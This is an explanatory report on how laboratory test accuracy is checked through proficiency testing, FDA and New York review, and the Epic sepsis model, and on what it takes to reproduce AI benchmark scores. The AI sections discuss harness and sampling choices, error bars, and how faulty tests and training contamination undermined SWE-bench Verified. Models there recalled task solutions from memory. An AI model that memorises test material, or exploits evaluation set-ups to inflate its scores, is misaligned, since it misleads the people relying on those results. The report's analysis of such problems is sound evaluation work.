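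The first time a laboratory's performance is unsuccessful, CMS may order staff training or technical help instead of imposing a penalty, unless patients are in immediate danger, the laboratory has a poor record, or it can't show that it has dealt with the problem. In those cases, or after further failures, CMS can impose fines, suspend Medicare payments, or suspend or limit the laboratory's certificate. A limit can apply only to the tests the laboratory failed. To get its certificate back, the laboratory has to wait at least six months and pass two rounds in a row. A laboratory that misses a round without an accepted reason scores zero for it.

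Members of the public can also ask for a laboratory's results, and laboratories must authorise their programme to release the data needed to make them available. Inspection findings are less open. CMS may publish the results of its own reinspections, but it may publish an accreditor's findings only if they relate to an enforcement action.

### Why the samples must be treated like patients' specimens

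A laboratory that knows which samples count towards its score has a reason to take special care with them. The rules therefore require the people who normally do the test to run the samples alongside patients' specimens, using the usual methods and number of repetitions. The person who does the test and the laboratory's director sign a statement that the laboratory did this. New York's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center, gives laboratories the same instructions.

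If a laboratory that is right 70% of the time ran each proficiency-testing sample three times and reported the majority answer, it would be right about 78% of the time on those samples. Its chance of passing a round would rise from 53% to about 70%, but its patients' results would be no more accurate, because it tested their specimens only once. Proficiency testing for AI models would need a similar rule against special treatment of test samples, because a developer can also spend extra effort on the tasks that are scored.

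Laboratories also must not discuss their results with one another before the deadline, even if they are sites of the same company. A laboratory that compared results with others could spot and change an unusual answer. In a small programme, laboratories that agreed on their answers could affect which answer the programme treated as correct.

The strictest rule forbids sending a sample to another laboratory, because the score would then measure the other laboratory's work. This can conflict with the rule about treating samples like patients' specimens, since some laboratories routinely send certain specimens elsewhere for confirmation. The ban takes priority, and the laboratory must stop at the point where it would normally send the specimen away. Congress returned to this subject in the Taking Essential Steps for Testing Act of 2012. Under the current rules, the penalty for an intentional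 referral depends on what the laboratory did:

- If it reported another laboratory's results as its own, or had already referred a sample in the recent past, CMS revokes its certificate for at least a year. The owner and operator generally can't run any certified laboratory during that time.
- If it obtained the other laboratory's results before the deadline but did not report them, CMS suspends or limits its certificate for less than a year, fines it and requires staff training.
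- If it sent a sample away but received no results before the deadline, it faces lesser penalties, such as a fine.

If a laboratory makes a first referral only because it was following its written procedure for confirming patients' results, the referral counts as improper but not intentional and brings lesser penalties.

Cheating therefore carries a much harsher penalty than failing, which gives a struggling laboratory a good reason to report its own results. Enforcement still depends heavily on paperwork and honesty. Laboratories must keep their records for two years, and a laboratory that receives another laboratory's sample must tell CMS. But an inspector who reads a signed statement two years later can't easily tell whether the laboratory ran the sample three times.

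### Reviews of the test itself

New York's Clinical Laboratory Evaluation Program comes closest to a regulator's review of laboratory-developed tests. It reviews evidence of analytical and clinical validity for certain tests before laboratories use them, according to Arnold & Porter. The state also keeps a public database of the tests it has approved. Laboratories elsewhere also seek a New York permit, and ARUP, part of the University of Utah, follows the program's requirements. But a laboratory that does not serve New York patients has no general duty to go through the process.

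H.R. 8890 would recognise favourable MolDX reviews along with New York's approvals. MolDX assesses whether a molecular test is useful enough for Medicare to pay for it, considering clinical utility as well as clinical validity. A refusal affects payment but does not take the test off the market. Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 and over, so a laboratory that sells prenatal tests, for example, has much less reason to seek a review.

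FDA premarket review covers the product as well as the evidence. Erica Livingston, a regulatory consultant, explains in MLO's *Build, buy, or borrow risk* that a cleared kit comes with validation that the agency has reviewed against the kit's intended use. The manufacturer must also control production so that batches perform consistently. Many moderate-risk kits go through premarket notification, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The highest-risk kits generally need premarket approval, which requires evidence that the product itself is safe and effective.

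A test's "intended use" limits how far anyone can rely on the review. Dietzen, who has run children's hospital laboratories, says in *LDTs in Flux* that many of the FDA-approved methods he uses were never tested in children. In his view, using them for a child is almost like using a laboratory-developed test.

Before the 2025 court ruling, the FDA expected to review some of the tests that laboratories developed themselves. According to NIH, these included tests that determine whether a patient should receive a particular drug, tests sold directly to consumers, and tests that screen blood donors. The ruling leaves the FDA much less basis for requiring those reviews.

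### What no routine check covers

Required proficiency testing covers specific substances and fields, and the eCFR's *Participation in Proficiency Testing for Laboratories Performing Nonwaived Testing* does not list genetics among its specialties. Voluntary programmes send laboratories samples for the more common genetic tests. Even for a listed substance, a laboratory need only test the samples with its main method, so a backup method can go unchecked. No routine check involves following patients to see whether the laboratory's results were right.

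The problem is greatest for rare tests. A proficiency testing programme needs at least ten participating laboratories to renew its approval for a given test. If only one laboratory performs a test, there is no group to set the correct answer. The federal rules then require the laboratory to verify its own accuracy at least twice a year, but do not prescribe how. It might exchange specimens with another laboratory that uses a different method, if one exists.

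Patients receive the drug busulfan before some transplants. Van Wijk, who works at the University of California, San Francisco's hospital system, says in *LDTs in Flux* that doctors use the level measured in a patient's blood to calculate the next dose. He knows of no FDA-cleared or approved test for busulfan, and it is not on the federal list of drugs that require proficiency testing. Inspectors can read a laboratory's validation records, but federal rules do not require anyone outside the laboratory to send it a sample with a known concentration of the drug.

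## How accurate are tests that no regulator reviewed?

For common cancer mutations, laboratories' own tests have done about as well as FDA-approved ones. On harder samples, some laboratories have done far worse than others. Regulators who reviewed laboratories' evidence have found serious faults in much of it. Nobody knows the overall error rate of laboratory-developed tests, because there is no complete list of tests to sample from and no consistent reporting of errors.

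### Common cancer mutations

The best-studied tests look for tumour mutations that help decide which drug a patient receives. *Comparison of Laboratory-Developed Tests and FDA-Approved Assays for BRAF, EGFR, and KRAS* (Kim, Bartley and colleagues, 2018) analysed 6,897 answers that laboratories gave in proficiency testing run by the College of American Pathologists. Laboratory-developed tests and FDA-approved assays were both right more than 97% of the time across the three genes combined. Results differed for a few individual mutations, but neither kind of test was consistently more accurate.

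In this comparison, more than 60% of the laboratories using an FDA-approved test had changed the approved procedure, for instance to accept other types of sample or samples with fewer tumour cells. A modified kit counts as a laboratory-developed test, so the FDA objected in the preamble to its 2024 rule that Kim and colleagues had mainly compared laboratory-developed tests with each other. The objection is fair, but the finding is also awkward for the FDA, because most of these laboratories had departed from the procedure it reviewed and their results were still nearly always right.

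Merker, Devereaux and colleagues (2019) report in *Proficiency testing of standardized samples shows very high interlaboratory agreement* that 111 laboratories correctly identified 98.3% of the mutations in the study using next-generation sequencing, which reads many stretches of DNA at once. *Performance and Cost Efficiency of KRAS Mutation Testing for Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* also found close agreement on KRAS among 40 French laboratories, even though they used different methods, some of them developed in-house. These laboratories reported one false positive among 1,128 results from preserved tissue.

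Kim, Merker and most of their co-authors had a stake in the subject. Kim told an interviewer, in *Most Laboratory Testing For Cancer-Causing Gene Mutations Found Reliable*, that everyone who wrote the first study was on the College's staff or its molecular oncology committee. The College accredits laboratories and sells them the proficiency testing that supplied the data. These ties don't make the numbers wrong, but they are a reason to look at what the laboratories had to do with the samples.

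### Harder samples

Merker and colleagues' samples contained ten mutations, each a change to a single letter of DNA. Each mutation was present in at least 15% of the DNA at its position, a percentage called the variant allele fraction. This fraction depends heavily on how much healthy tissue is mixed in with the tumour. If every tumour cell carries the mutation on one of its two copies of a gene, and 30% of the cells in the sample are tumour cells, the fraction is 15%. If only 10% are tumour cells, the fraction is 5%, and the mutation is harder to tell apart from the errors that sequencing machines make. Merker and colleagues said that lower fractions and other types of mutation needed further study.

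Test performance can drop quickly. The organisers of a British quality scheme sent laboratories a manufactured sample with KRAS mutations at a fraction of 4.3%. *Results of the UK NEQAS for Molecular Genetics reference sample analysis* reports that between 36.8% and 69% of laboratories identified the clinically relevant mutations. The scheme was open to laboratories using commercial kits as well as those using their own methods, so the result reflects the difficulty of the sample more than who designed the test.

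The most disputed American study is the SPOT/Dx pilot. Pfeifer and colleagues (2022), in *Reference Samples to Compare Next-Generation Sequencing Test Performance*, sent volunteer laboratories samples containing mutations in the related genes KRAS and NRAS. Patients with these mutations do not benefit from panitumumab, a drug for advanced bowel cancer. The mutations were present at fractions of 5% or 15%, and some changed two or three neighbouring letters of DNA instead of one.

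Laboratories received the mutations in two forms. The "wet" samples were engineered human cells, preserved like biopsy tissue, so they tested the whole process. For the "dry" samples, each laboratory sequenced an ordinary cell line and sent in the data file. A contractor wrote mutations into the file and returned it, and the laboratory ran it through its software again. Because the mutations were added after sequencing, a mistake on a dry sample must come from the software or the people interpreting its output.

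Nineteen laboratories analysed both forms. Seven reported every mutation correctly, three made fewer than five errors, and nine made five or more. Most of the errors were false negatives, which are more dangerous here because a patient whose mutation goes undetected may lose time on a drug that cannot help. A laboratory running the FDA-approved test for the same purpose made no errors.

*Diagnostic Quality Assurance Pilot* (Allen, Aronson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the errors were mainly in the two- and three-letter changes and in mutations near the lowest level a laboratory's test could detect. The two- and three-letter changes also caused errors on dry samples, so the pilot's technical leaders suspected outdated software.

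### Was the pilot too hard?

At a 2020 meeting about the results, some pathologists complained that the pilot was "intended to force labs to failure". Several of the mutations are very rare, and an insurer's representative asked how relevant they could be if doctors had seen five or fewer cases. The organisers replied that they had taken the mutations from the approved test's own list, and that nobody had called the samples too difficult until the results came in. They also said they had counted an error only when a mutation was above the laboratory's own stated detection limit. Many laboratories claim to detect mutations at 5%, so it seems reasonable to check whether they can.

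The choice of mutations favoured the approved test, though, because the pilot measured everyone against the mutations that test was built to detect. The sponsors also had an interest. Amgen, which makes panitumumab, and Illumina, which makes the approved test, had proposed that test for the pilot. On the other hand, the College of American Pathologists helped run the pilot, and the laboratories were volunteers. Some members of the steering committee wondered whether other laboratories would do worse.

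The pilot also did not examine effects on patients. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that it did not collect the reports that laboratories would have sent to doctors, which might have included a warning about an uncertain result. If a laboratory found a mutation but named it wrongly, the doctor would still have known not to prescribe panitumumab.

### The same results counted two ways

Zehir, Nardi and colleagues (2024), in *SPOT/Dx Pilot Reanalysis and College of American Pathologists Proficiency Testing*, rescored the pilot by the methods of the College's regular programme and adjusted for what they considered flaws in its design. They then compared the scores with the programme's own results from 2019 to 2022:

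| Type of mutation | Detected in the pilot | Detected in regular proficiency testing |
|---|---:|---:|
| One letter changed | 96.8% (716 of 740) | 97.2% (2,671 of 2,748) |
| Several letters changed | 81.1% (129 of 159) | 91.8% (1,853 of 2,019) |

The two sources nearly agree on the easier mutations. Multi-letter changes made up 18% of the answers in the pilot but 56% of the misses, so much of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from how many hard mutations each one included. Laboratories may also have improved, since they detected five multi-letter changes 97.3% of the time in the College's 2022 testing.

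Zehir and colleagues concluded that laboratories detect single-letter DNA changes proficiently, and that the pilot should not influence policy on all molecular cancer tests. Using the same reanalysis, the FDA counted laboratories rather than individual answers. It found that only eight of the 19 laboratories had reported every mutation correctly, one more than in the original analysis, and that four still had more than five errors.

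Both counts are right. Across the two rows of the table, laboratories detected 94% of the mutations in the pilot, yet fewer than half of the laboratories had a perfect record. A perfect record is hard to achieve when there are many questions. A laboratory with a 97% chance of getting each answer right would get all 36 right only about a third of the time. But it would make more than five errors well under 1% of the time, so bad luck is a poor explanation for the four laboratories out of 19 that did. Some of those four probably had a recurring fault.

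A patient's sample usually goes to one laboratory, and an average across laboratories can hide a bad one. In the scheme described in *The Italian external quality assessment for RAS testing in colorectal carcinoma*, individual genetic results were wrong only 1.3% to 3% of the time, depending on the method, but 23 of the 88 centres had at least one false positive or false negative across ten specimens. Another nine missed the deadline, so 36% failed the first round. After a second round, 79 of the 88 had passed.

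The FDA argued more broadly that proficiency testing can't establish whether a test is valid, because the samples are often artificial and too easy, they may skip part of the procedure, and the laboratory knows it is being tested. These are real weaknesses, but the SPOT/Dx pilot also used engineered samples, and its laboratories also knew they were being tested. The agency's stronger argument is that the pilot's samples resembled biopsies more closely and that its results can be examined laboratory by laboratory.

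### What reviewers found in laboratories' evidence

All these studies tested laboratories' answers. Regulators have also read the evidence behind the tests, and their findings are considerably worse.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, laboratories needed emergency authorisation from the FDA for their coronavirus tests, so the agency saw evidence it would not normally have received. *Covid-19 Molecular Diagnostic Testing*, an article by FDA officials in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports that 82 of 125 requests from laboratories had problems with the test's design or validation. The FDA refused several, but in most cases it worked with the laboratory to fix the problem so that testing could continue.

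The high two-thirds figure does not mean that two-thirds of the tests gave bad results. Laboratories were working in an emergency, short of chemicals and under pressure to expand. One academic medical centre told the FDA that it had deliberately submitted minimal data to get early feedback on what the agency wanted. The FDA answered that it had asked for less evidence than usual, that many supposedly complete applications still fell short, and that many of the laboratories were already using the tests on patients.

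The officials also reported similar problems among commercial manufacturers, which weakens the claim that laboratories are worse at validating tests than companies that sell kits. These findings also support outside review, because in both groups reviewers found faults that the developers had missed or had hoped to deal with later.

New York State reviews laboratories' test applications in ordinary times. It told the FDA that more than half could not be approved as first submitted, because of design flaws, inadequate validation data and problems with procedures. Some of these applications were presumably incomplete rather than wrong, but New York described at least one test with an error that would have endangered patients.

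One disputed case shows what a regulator's review involves. In 2021 a laboratory asked the FDA to clear a test that tracks how much disease remains in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. According to the agency, the laboratory tested sample stability on only one specimen, not the recommended ten or more, and provided no data on substances that might interfere with the result. The laboratory cited three studies in leading journals. The FDA replied that one was only a feasibility study, another used a different version of the test, and the third concerned a different disease. The laboratory withdrew its application. It maintains that its data were sufficient, that the process took nine years and cost more than $1 million, and that the test has become standard care. The FDA says much of that time was spent on consultations the laboratory requested before applying.

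The leukaemia test may still be accurate, but the laboratory's studies didn't show this to the FDA's satisfaction. In its summary of the wider evidence, the agency said there was "fundamental uncertainty" about whether laboratory-developed tests give accurate results, but it did not claim that all of them are bad.

The FDA also stopped relying on some of its evidence during the rulemaking. It agreed that a study of one type of cancer test, which had found wide variation among laboratories, did not show that the laboratories' tests were worse than FDA-authorised ones. It stopped citing a lung cancer study after a critic pointed out that a company with a commercial interest had written and paid for it.

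FDA review before sale does not catch every flaw. Several manufacturers' reviewed tests gave wrong results for people taking high doses of biotin, a vitamin supplement, because the tests used biotin in their chemistry. The FDA noticed the pattern in error reports from different companies, and manufacturers redesigned their tests. But the FDA had no way to find laboratory-developed tests with the same flaw, because laboratories did not have to list their tests with the agency. It thinks some may still be in use.

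### Twenty case studies and Theranos

In November 2015 the FDA published *The Public Health Evidence for FDA Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests*, which described 20 tests that the agency said had harmed or might have harmed patients. In *FDA Releases Report Detailing Problematic Laboratory Developed Tests*, Sachs (2015) notes that the FDA's report came out just before a congressional hearing, and suggests that questions about evidence of harm at an earlier hearing may have prompted the timing.

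The Association for Molecular Pathology's *Facts FDA Ignored* (2015) went through the cases and disputed the agency's use of them. Progress Educational Trust's *FDA concerned over lab test loophole* reports that some members of Congress also thought 20 examples were too few. This criticism is fair, because anyone looking for bad tests among many thousands will find 20, and the examples can't show how common bad tests are. But the small number isn't reassuring either, because laboratories had no general duty to tell the FDA about errors.

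Case studies are better at showing how harm happens. In its January 2017 discussion paper, the FDA described ovarian cancer screening tests that laboratories had offered to women without symptoms. Some women had unnecessary major surgery before the tests proved ineffective.

The best-known case is Theranos, a Californian company that said it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. It offered its tests as laboratory-developed, so most reached patients without FDA review. In October 2015 the *Wall Street Journal*, citing former employees, reported that the company ran only a small share of its tests on its own device. Fortune (2015) linked the affair to the FDA's campaign for oversight and mentioned the newspaper's allegation that Theranos had cheated on proficiency testing. Former employees said its device and ordinary commercial machines had given different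 results on the same samples, and that managers had told staff to report the commercial machines' results.

CLIA inspectors found problems at Theranos's laboratory serious enough to put patients in immediate danger. Theranos voided two years of results from its device, and in 2016 CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate. In 2022, a jury convicted the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

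Supporters of FDA review cite Theranos because the company sold its tests for years without showing a regulator that they worked. Opponents cite it because CLIA inspectors closed the laboratory using powers they already had, although the decisive inspection came after employees had complained and many patients had received results. Because Theranos was a fraud, the case is weak evidence about the accuracy of tests at an ordinary hospital laboratory.

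### Correct measurements and wrong conclusions

Nearly all the reassuring studies measure only analytical validity. Patients can still be misled when the measurement is right.

*RAS testing in metastatic colorectal cancer* compared RAS results from 17 Dutch centres with those of a reference laboratory. RAS is the group of genes that includes KRAS and NRAS. The centres and the laboratory agreed on all 163 results where both had run the same test. The laboratory also found three mutations that the centres missed because their tests did not cover those parts of the genes. In those three cases, a doctor who took the centre's negative result to mean that there was no RAS mutation would have been wrong.

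A laboratory can also read a gene correctly but misjudge what it means. The FDA cites a 2016 study by Manrai and colleagues on genetic tests for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle. Several patients of African descent had been told that they carried a disease-causing variant. The variant was harmless, but laboratories had too little genetic data from people of African descent to recognise this. The agency conceded that tests it reviews face the same shortage of data, but argued that their labels would at least describe the populations in which the makers had validated them.

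When the FDA cited a *New York Times* investigation of prenatal screening tests, critics replied that a false positive on a screening test isn't a failure of the test, because screening is only meant to identify pregnancies that need a diagnostic test. The FDA agreed about the purpose of screening but said doctors and patients needed clearer information about how often a positive result is wrong.

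Laboratories would find it hard to measure how often a positive result is right for the rarest conditions. Suppose a condition affects 1 fetus in 10,000 and a test detects every case. The test must wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 10,000 healthy pregnancies for even half of its positive results to be right. To show this with 95% confidence, a laboratory would need to test about 30,000 healthy pregnancies without a false positive, far more than most laboratories can include in their own studies.

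### The Epic sepsis model

One well-known check of a developer's accuracy claim concerned an AI model that hospitals used to detect sepsis earlier. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built the model to calculate a patient's risk of sepsis from the data in the record, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It was a prediction model rather than a laboratory test, but its users also had little independent evidence beyond the developer's figures.

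Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63.

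At the hospital's chosen alert level, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. A hospital that trusted the developer's figures would have expected far fewer missed cases and false alarms.

Part of the problem was timing. A model can score well by recognising patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis, which is of little use to those doctors. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this on about 77,000 stays at the same hospital. The model's AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole stay, including those made too late to serve as an early warning. It fell to 0.62 when they used only predictions from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to roughly chance when they excluded those made after doctors had begun to act on their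 suspicions.

Epic had changed the model by then. STAT, a health news outlet, reported in 2022 that the new version used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and depended less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The Michigan figures come from the original version, so they don't show how accurate the new one is. But a model trained separately at each hospital may perform differently at each, so a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence of how the model will perform at another.

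## What would it take to reproduce an AI company's reported result?

To reproduce a company's score, an outsider needs the same version of the model, the same questions, the software and settings the company used, and enough repeat runs to tell a real difference from luck. Published results often omit some of this. The US standards agency NIST sought comments on draft guidance until March 2026. Its notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices for reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". Even an exactly reproduced score can be misleading if the questions are faulty or the model saw the answers in training.

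### Choices that move a score

For a question-and-answer test, an evaluator needs little more than a prompt, a few settings and a rule for reading the answer. On a task such as fixing software, the model works as an agent, taking many steps, running commands and responding to the results. It does this through software called a harness or scaffold, which supplies the prompts and tools, keeps track of earlier steps and controls whether the model can retry after a mistake.

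Epoch AI reports that changing the harness made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Prompt wording matters less on simple tests. GPQA-Diamond has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and the programs commonly used to run it have different prompts and temperatures (the setting for how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words). When Epoch tried several combinations on one model, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance with so few questions.

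An outsider also has to reach the right model. LayerLens' *What a benchmark score actually measures*, a blog post by an evaluation vendor, warns that providers change the model behind an unchanged name, so a score from May might not be reproducible in July. Companies other than the developer often host open-weight models, and Epoch found that some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing. One host didn't receive the setting for how long the model should reason, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels. Scores can also depend on the interface used to connect to the model. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on one benchmark between its own interface and the standard one.

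The computer on which an agent works also affects its results. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running the same Claude model, with the same harness, under six different limits on computing resources. Each run used the same tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which models work through a command line. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra capacity mostly prevented crashes. Beyond that, it let the model solve tasks in ways that tighter limits had prevented. In one statistics task, some models first installed a large collection of software packages and ran out of memory before writing any code, while others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed much less memory.

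Letting a model use more computation during a test can also raise its score. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, which OpenAI published in May 2026, cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models tried to break into simulated computer networks. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest limit, so the tests did not show the most the models could do.

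Evaluators that name the same benchmark do not always use the same tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5, Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Epoch uses 484, because some tasks did not run reliably on their systems. If a model solved 80% of 477 tasks but would have failed the other 23, its score on the full set would be 76.3%. The effect is usually much smaller. Epoch calculated that leaving out its 16 tasks would change one model's score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

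The answers then need to be graded. Automatic tests can grade code, but a second AI model often grades written answers, and the choice of that model can noticeably change the result. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of AI institutes in nine countries and the EU, recommends checking automatic grades against human judgement on a representative sample. It also recommends applying the same grading criteria to every model, but it allows more flexibility with prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do.

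### Eight tries at the same task

A company can give a model several attempts at each task and count them in different ways. Suppose a model solves each task 30% of the time and its attempts are independent. The chance that it fails eight times in a row is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. The model therefore scores about 94% if the company gives credit for any success in eight tries, but 30% if the company averages them. The company can honestly report either figure if it explains how it counted.

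The general formula for the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Here p is the chance of solving the task in one try. Applying the formula to an average score assumes that all tasks are equally hard, which overstates the benefit of retrying:

| Difficulty of the tasks | Average score on one try | Solved at least once in eight tries |
|---|---:|---:|
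| The model solves every task 30% of the time | 30% | 94% |
| It solves half the tasks 50% of the time and half 10% of the time | 30% | 78% |
| It always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest | 30% | 30% |

Real benchmarks fall between the extremes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several open-weight models repeatedly on SWE-bench Verified. One model solved 34.4% of tasks on an average try, 52.9% at least once in five tries, and 15.5% on all five. If all the tasks had been equally difficult, the last two figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. The model could therefore solve some tasks reliably but had little chance on many others.

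The right way to count successes depends on the claim. A programmer who asks for one fix cares about the average success rate, since eight attempts are of limited use without an easy way to recognise the good one. A hacker can often see at once whether an attack has worked, and can keep trying. OpenAI therefore recommends reporting the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate. If an attack works 2% of the time and each independent try costs $20, a success takes 50 tries on average and costs $1,000. Many criminals could afford that, so a low success rate doesn't by itself show that the risk is low.

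### Do 74% and 70% disagree?

Even with a single try per task, scores change from one run to the next. Bjarnason and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature, running each ten times on the same 500 tasks. For each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should in theory make a model give the same answer every time, did not remove the variation. Two attempts at a task often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and small early differences led to different strategies.

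Suppose a developer reports 74% on 500 questions and an outsider gets 70%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard way to judge such a gap. The standard error is the typical amount by which a score would vary by chance, and for right-or-wrong questions it is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With n = 500, the standard error is 1.96 percentage points for the developer's score and 2.05 for the outsider's. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1.96² + 2.05²), or 2.84 points. The 4-point gap is about 1.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time, so these totals are weak evidence that anything is wrong.

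But the independent calculation throws away useful information. The developer and the outsider used the same questions, and a question that is easy in one run is usually easy in the other. Comparing the runs question by question removes much of the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. In every row of the next table, the developer's run has 370 correct answers and the outsider's has 350:

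| Both runs correct | Only developer's run correct | Only outsider's run correct | Neither correct | Gap, in standard errors |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 259 | 111 | 91 | 39 | 1.4 |
| 290 | 80 | 60 | 70 | 1.7 |
| 340 | 30 | 10 | 120 | 3.2 |

The first row is what one would expect if success in one run were unrelated to success in the other. In the last row, the runs disagree on only 40 questions, and the developer's run is right on 30 of them. If each disagreement were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 0.2% of the time. The same two totals can therefore be consistent with luck or be strong evidence of a real difference, and an outsider needs the developer's result on each question to tell which.

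The individual results can also help explain the gap. The outsider might find that most of the 30 tasks need a software package that was missing from the test computer. In that case, the developer's score may be right and the outsider's set-up faulty.

Repeating the test also helps. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation between runs was often around 1.5 points. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a 4-point gap would be suspicious but not conclusive. If each side averaged ten runs, that standard deviation would fall to about 0.7 points, and a 4-point gap would almost certainly mean that the two sides had tested different things.

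*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much these methods can improve comparisons between models on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. Two models typically have to differ by 11 points before the gap is statistically significant. Comparing them question by question lowers the threshold to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

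Rerunning the same questions, however many times, can't show how the model would do on different ones. The uncertainty about that depends on the number and variety of questions in the test. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions concern the same passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by treating every question as independent. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects, so they may also give a less precise estimate than 500 unrelated tasks would.

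### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three reviewers for each, and OpenAI kept 500. Companies widely used the benchmark to compare their models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended that developers stop reporting scores on it. This criticism is more credible because OpenAI helped build the benchmark.

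The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the automatic tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One task was to make a program read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data to expect. The tests tried to import a function named "get_annotation", but the task description did not mention that name, so a model could fix the problem and still fail because it had named its function something else. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for work that was not in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function,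 while the tests covered three.

OpenAI chose tasks that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty tasks alone are 16% of the 500. If no model could pass them without luck or inside knowledge, the highest score possible without either would be about 84%, only slightly above the best score at the time.

Some models had been trained on information about the tasks used to test them, a problem researchers call contamination. The tasks come from public software projects, whose code and discussions also end up in the data that companies use to train models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required an option called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that this option had appeared in a later version of the software.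 Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had improved over the previous six months, though contamination may not explain every solution.

OpenAI then gave GPT-5 the solutions and up to 15 turns of conversation to find out what other models remembered. A second model checked that GPT-5 had not given away too much. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change and quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task and its solution from only the task's identification number. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 reproduced an exact solution from a short hint. These examples show that all three companies' models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points each model gained as a result.

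Rerunning the tests would not have revealed any of this, because an outsider with the same model and the same tests would have reproduced the score, including the points that came from memory and those lost to faulty tests. METR's study with project maintainers showed that the grader can also be too lenient.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, has had similar trouble. Epoch AI gives an error rate of 43% for the main part of the benchmark's first version. For coding, OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model could reproduce a complete solution from memory. But OpenAI was reporting results on the public part of SWE-bench Pro, so contamination could easily become a problem again.

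### Rerunning, retesting and reviewing

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how outsiders can check safety claims. The Forum is an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, so its categories reflect what companies are prepared to consider. "Confirmation" covers both rerunning a developer's tests and reviewing its evidence. "Robustness" means testing the same claim by methods the outsider chooses. "Supplementation" means lending the company expertise or staff, which may improve its work but doesn't check it.

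| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same test | Lucky runs, programming errors, results that depend on a small detail of the prompt | Faulty questions, or a test that has little to do with the claim |
| Test the claim by other methods | Abilities or weaknesses that the developer's tests overlooked | Errors in the developer's own figures |
| Review the evidence | Poor test design, or conclusions that go further than the results | Mistakes that appear only when somebody runs the test |

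A company might claim that its model cannot give meaningful help with a biological weapon, citing a low score on questions about laboratory methods. An outsider could rerun those questions to confirm the score. Biologists could write their own tasks or try to get past the model's safeguards. Reviewers could check whether the questions measure the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology, and whether the company treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, which the Forum lists as a common error. A claim like this needs all three checks, because confirming the score shows very little if the questions don't measure the right ability.

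Full replication is expensive, so the Forum suggests concentrating on results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. If a model falls just below the level at which the company would have to add safeguards, a small error could change the decision. In 2024 the AI Security Institute described a similar way to save effort, starting with automated tests that take a few days and, if those results were worrying, moving on to expert testing that can last weeks.

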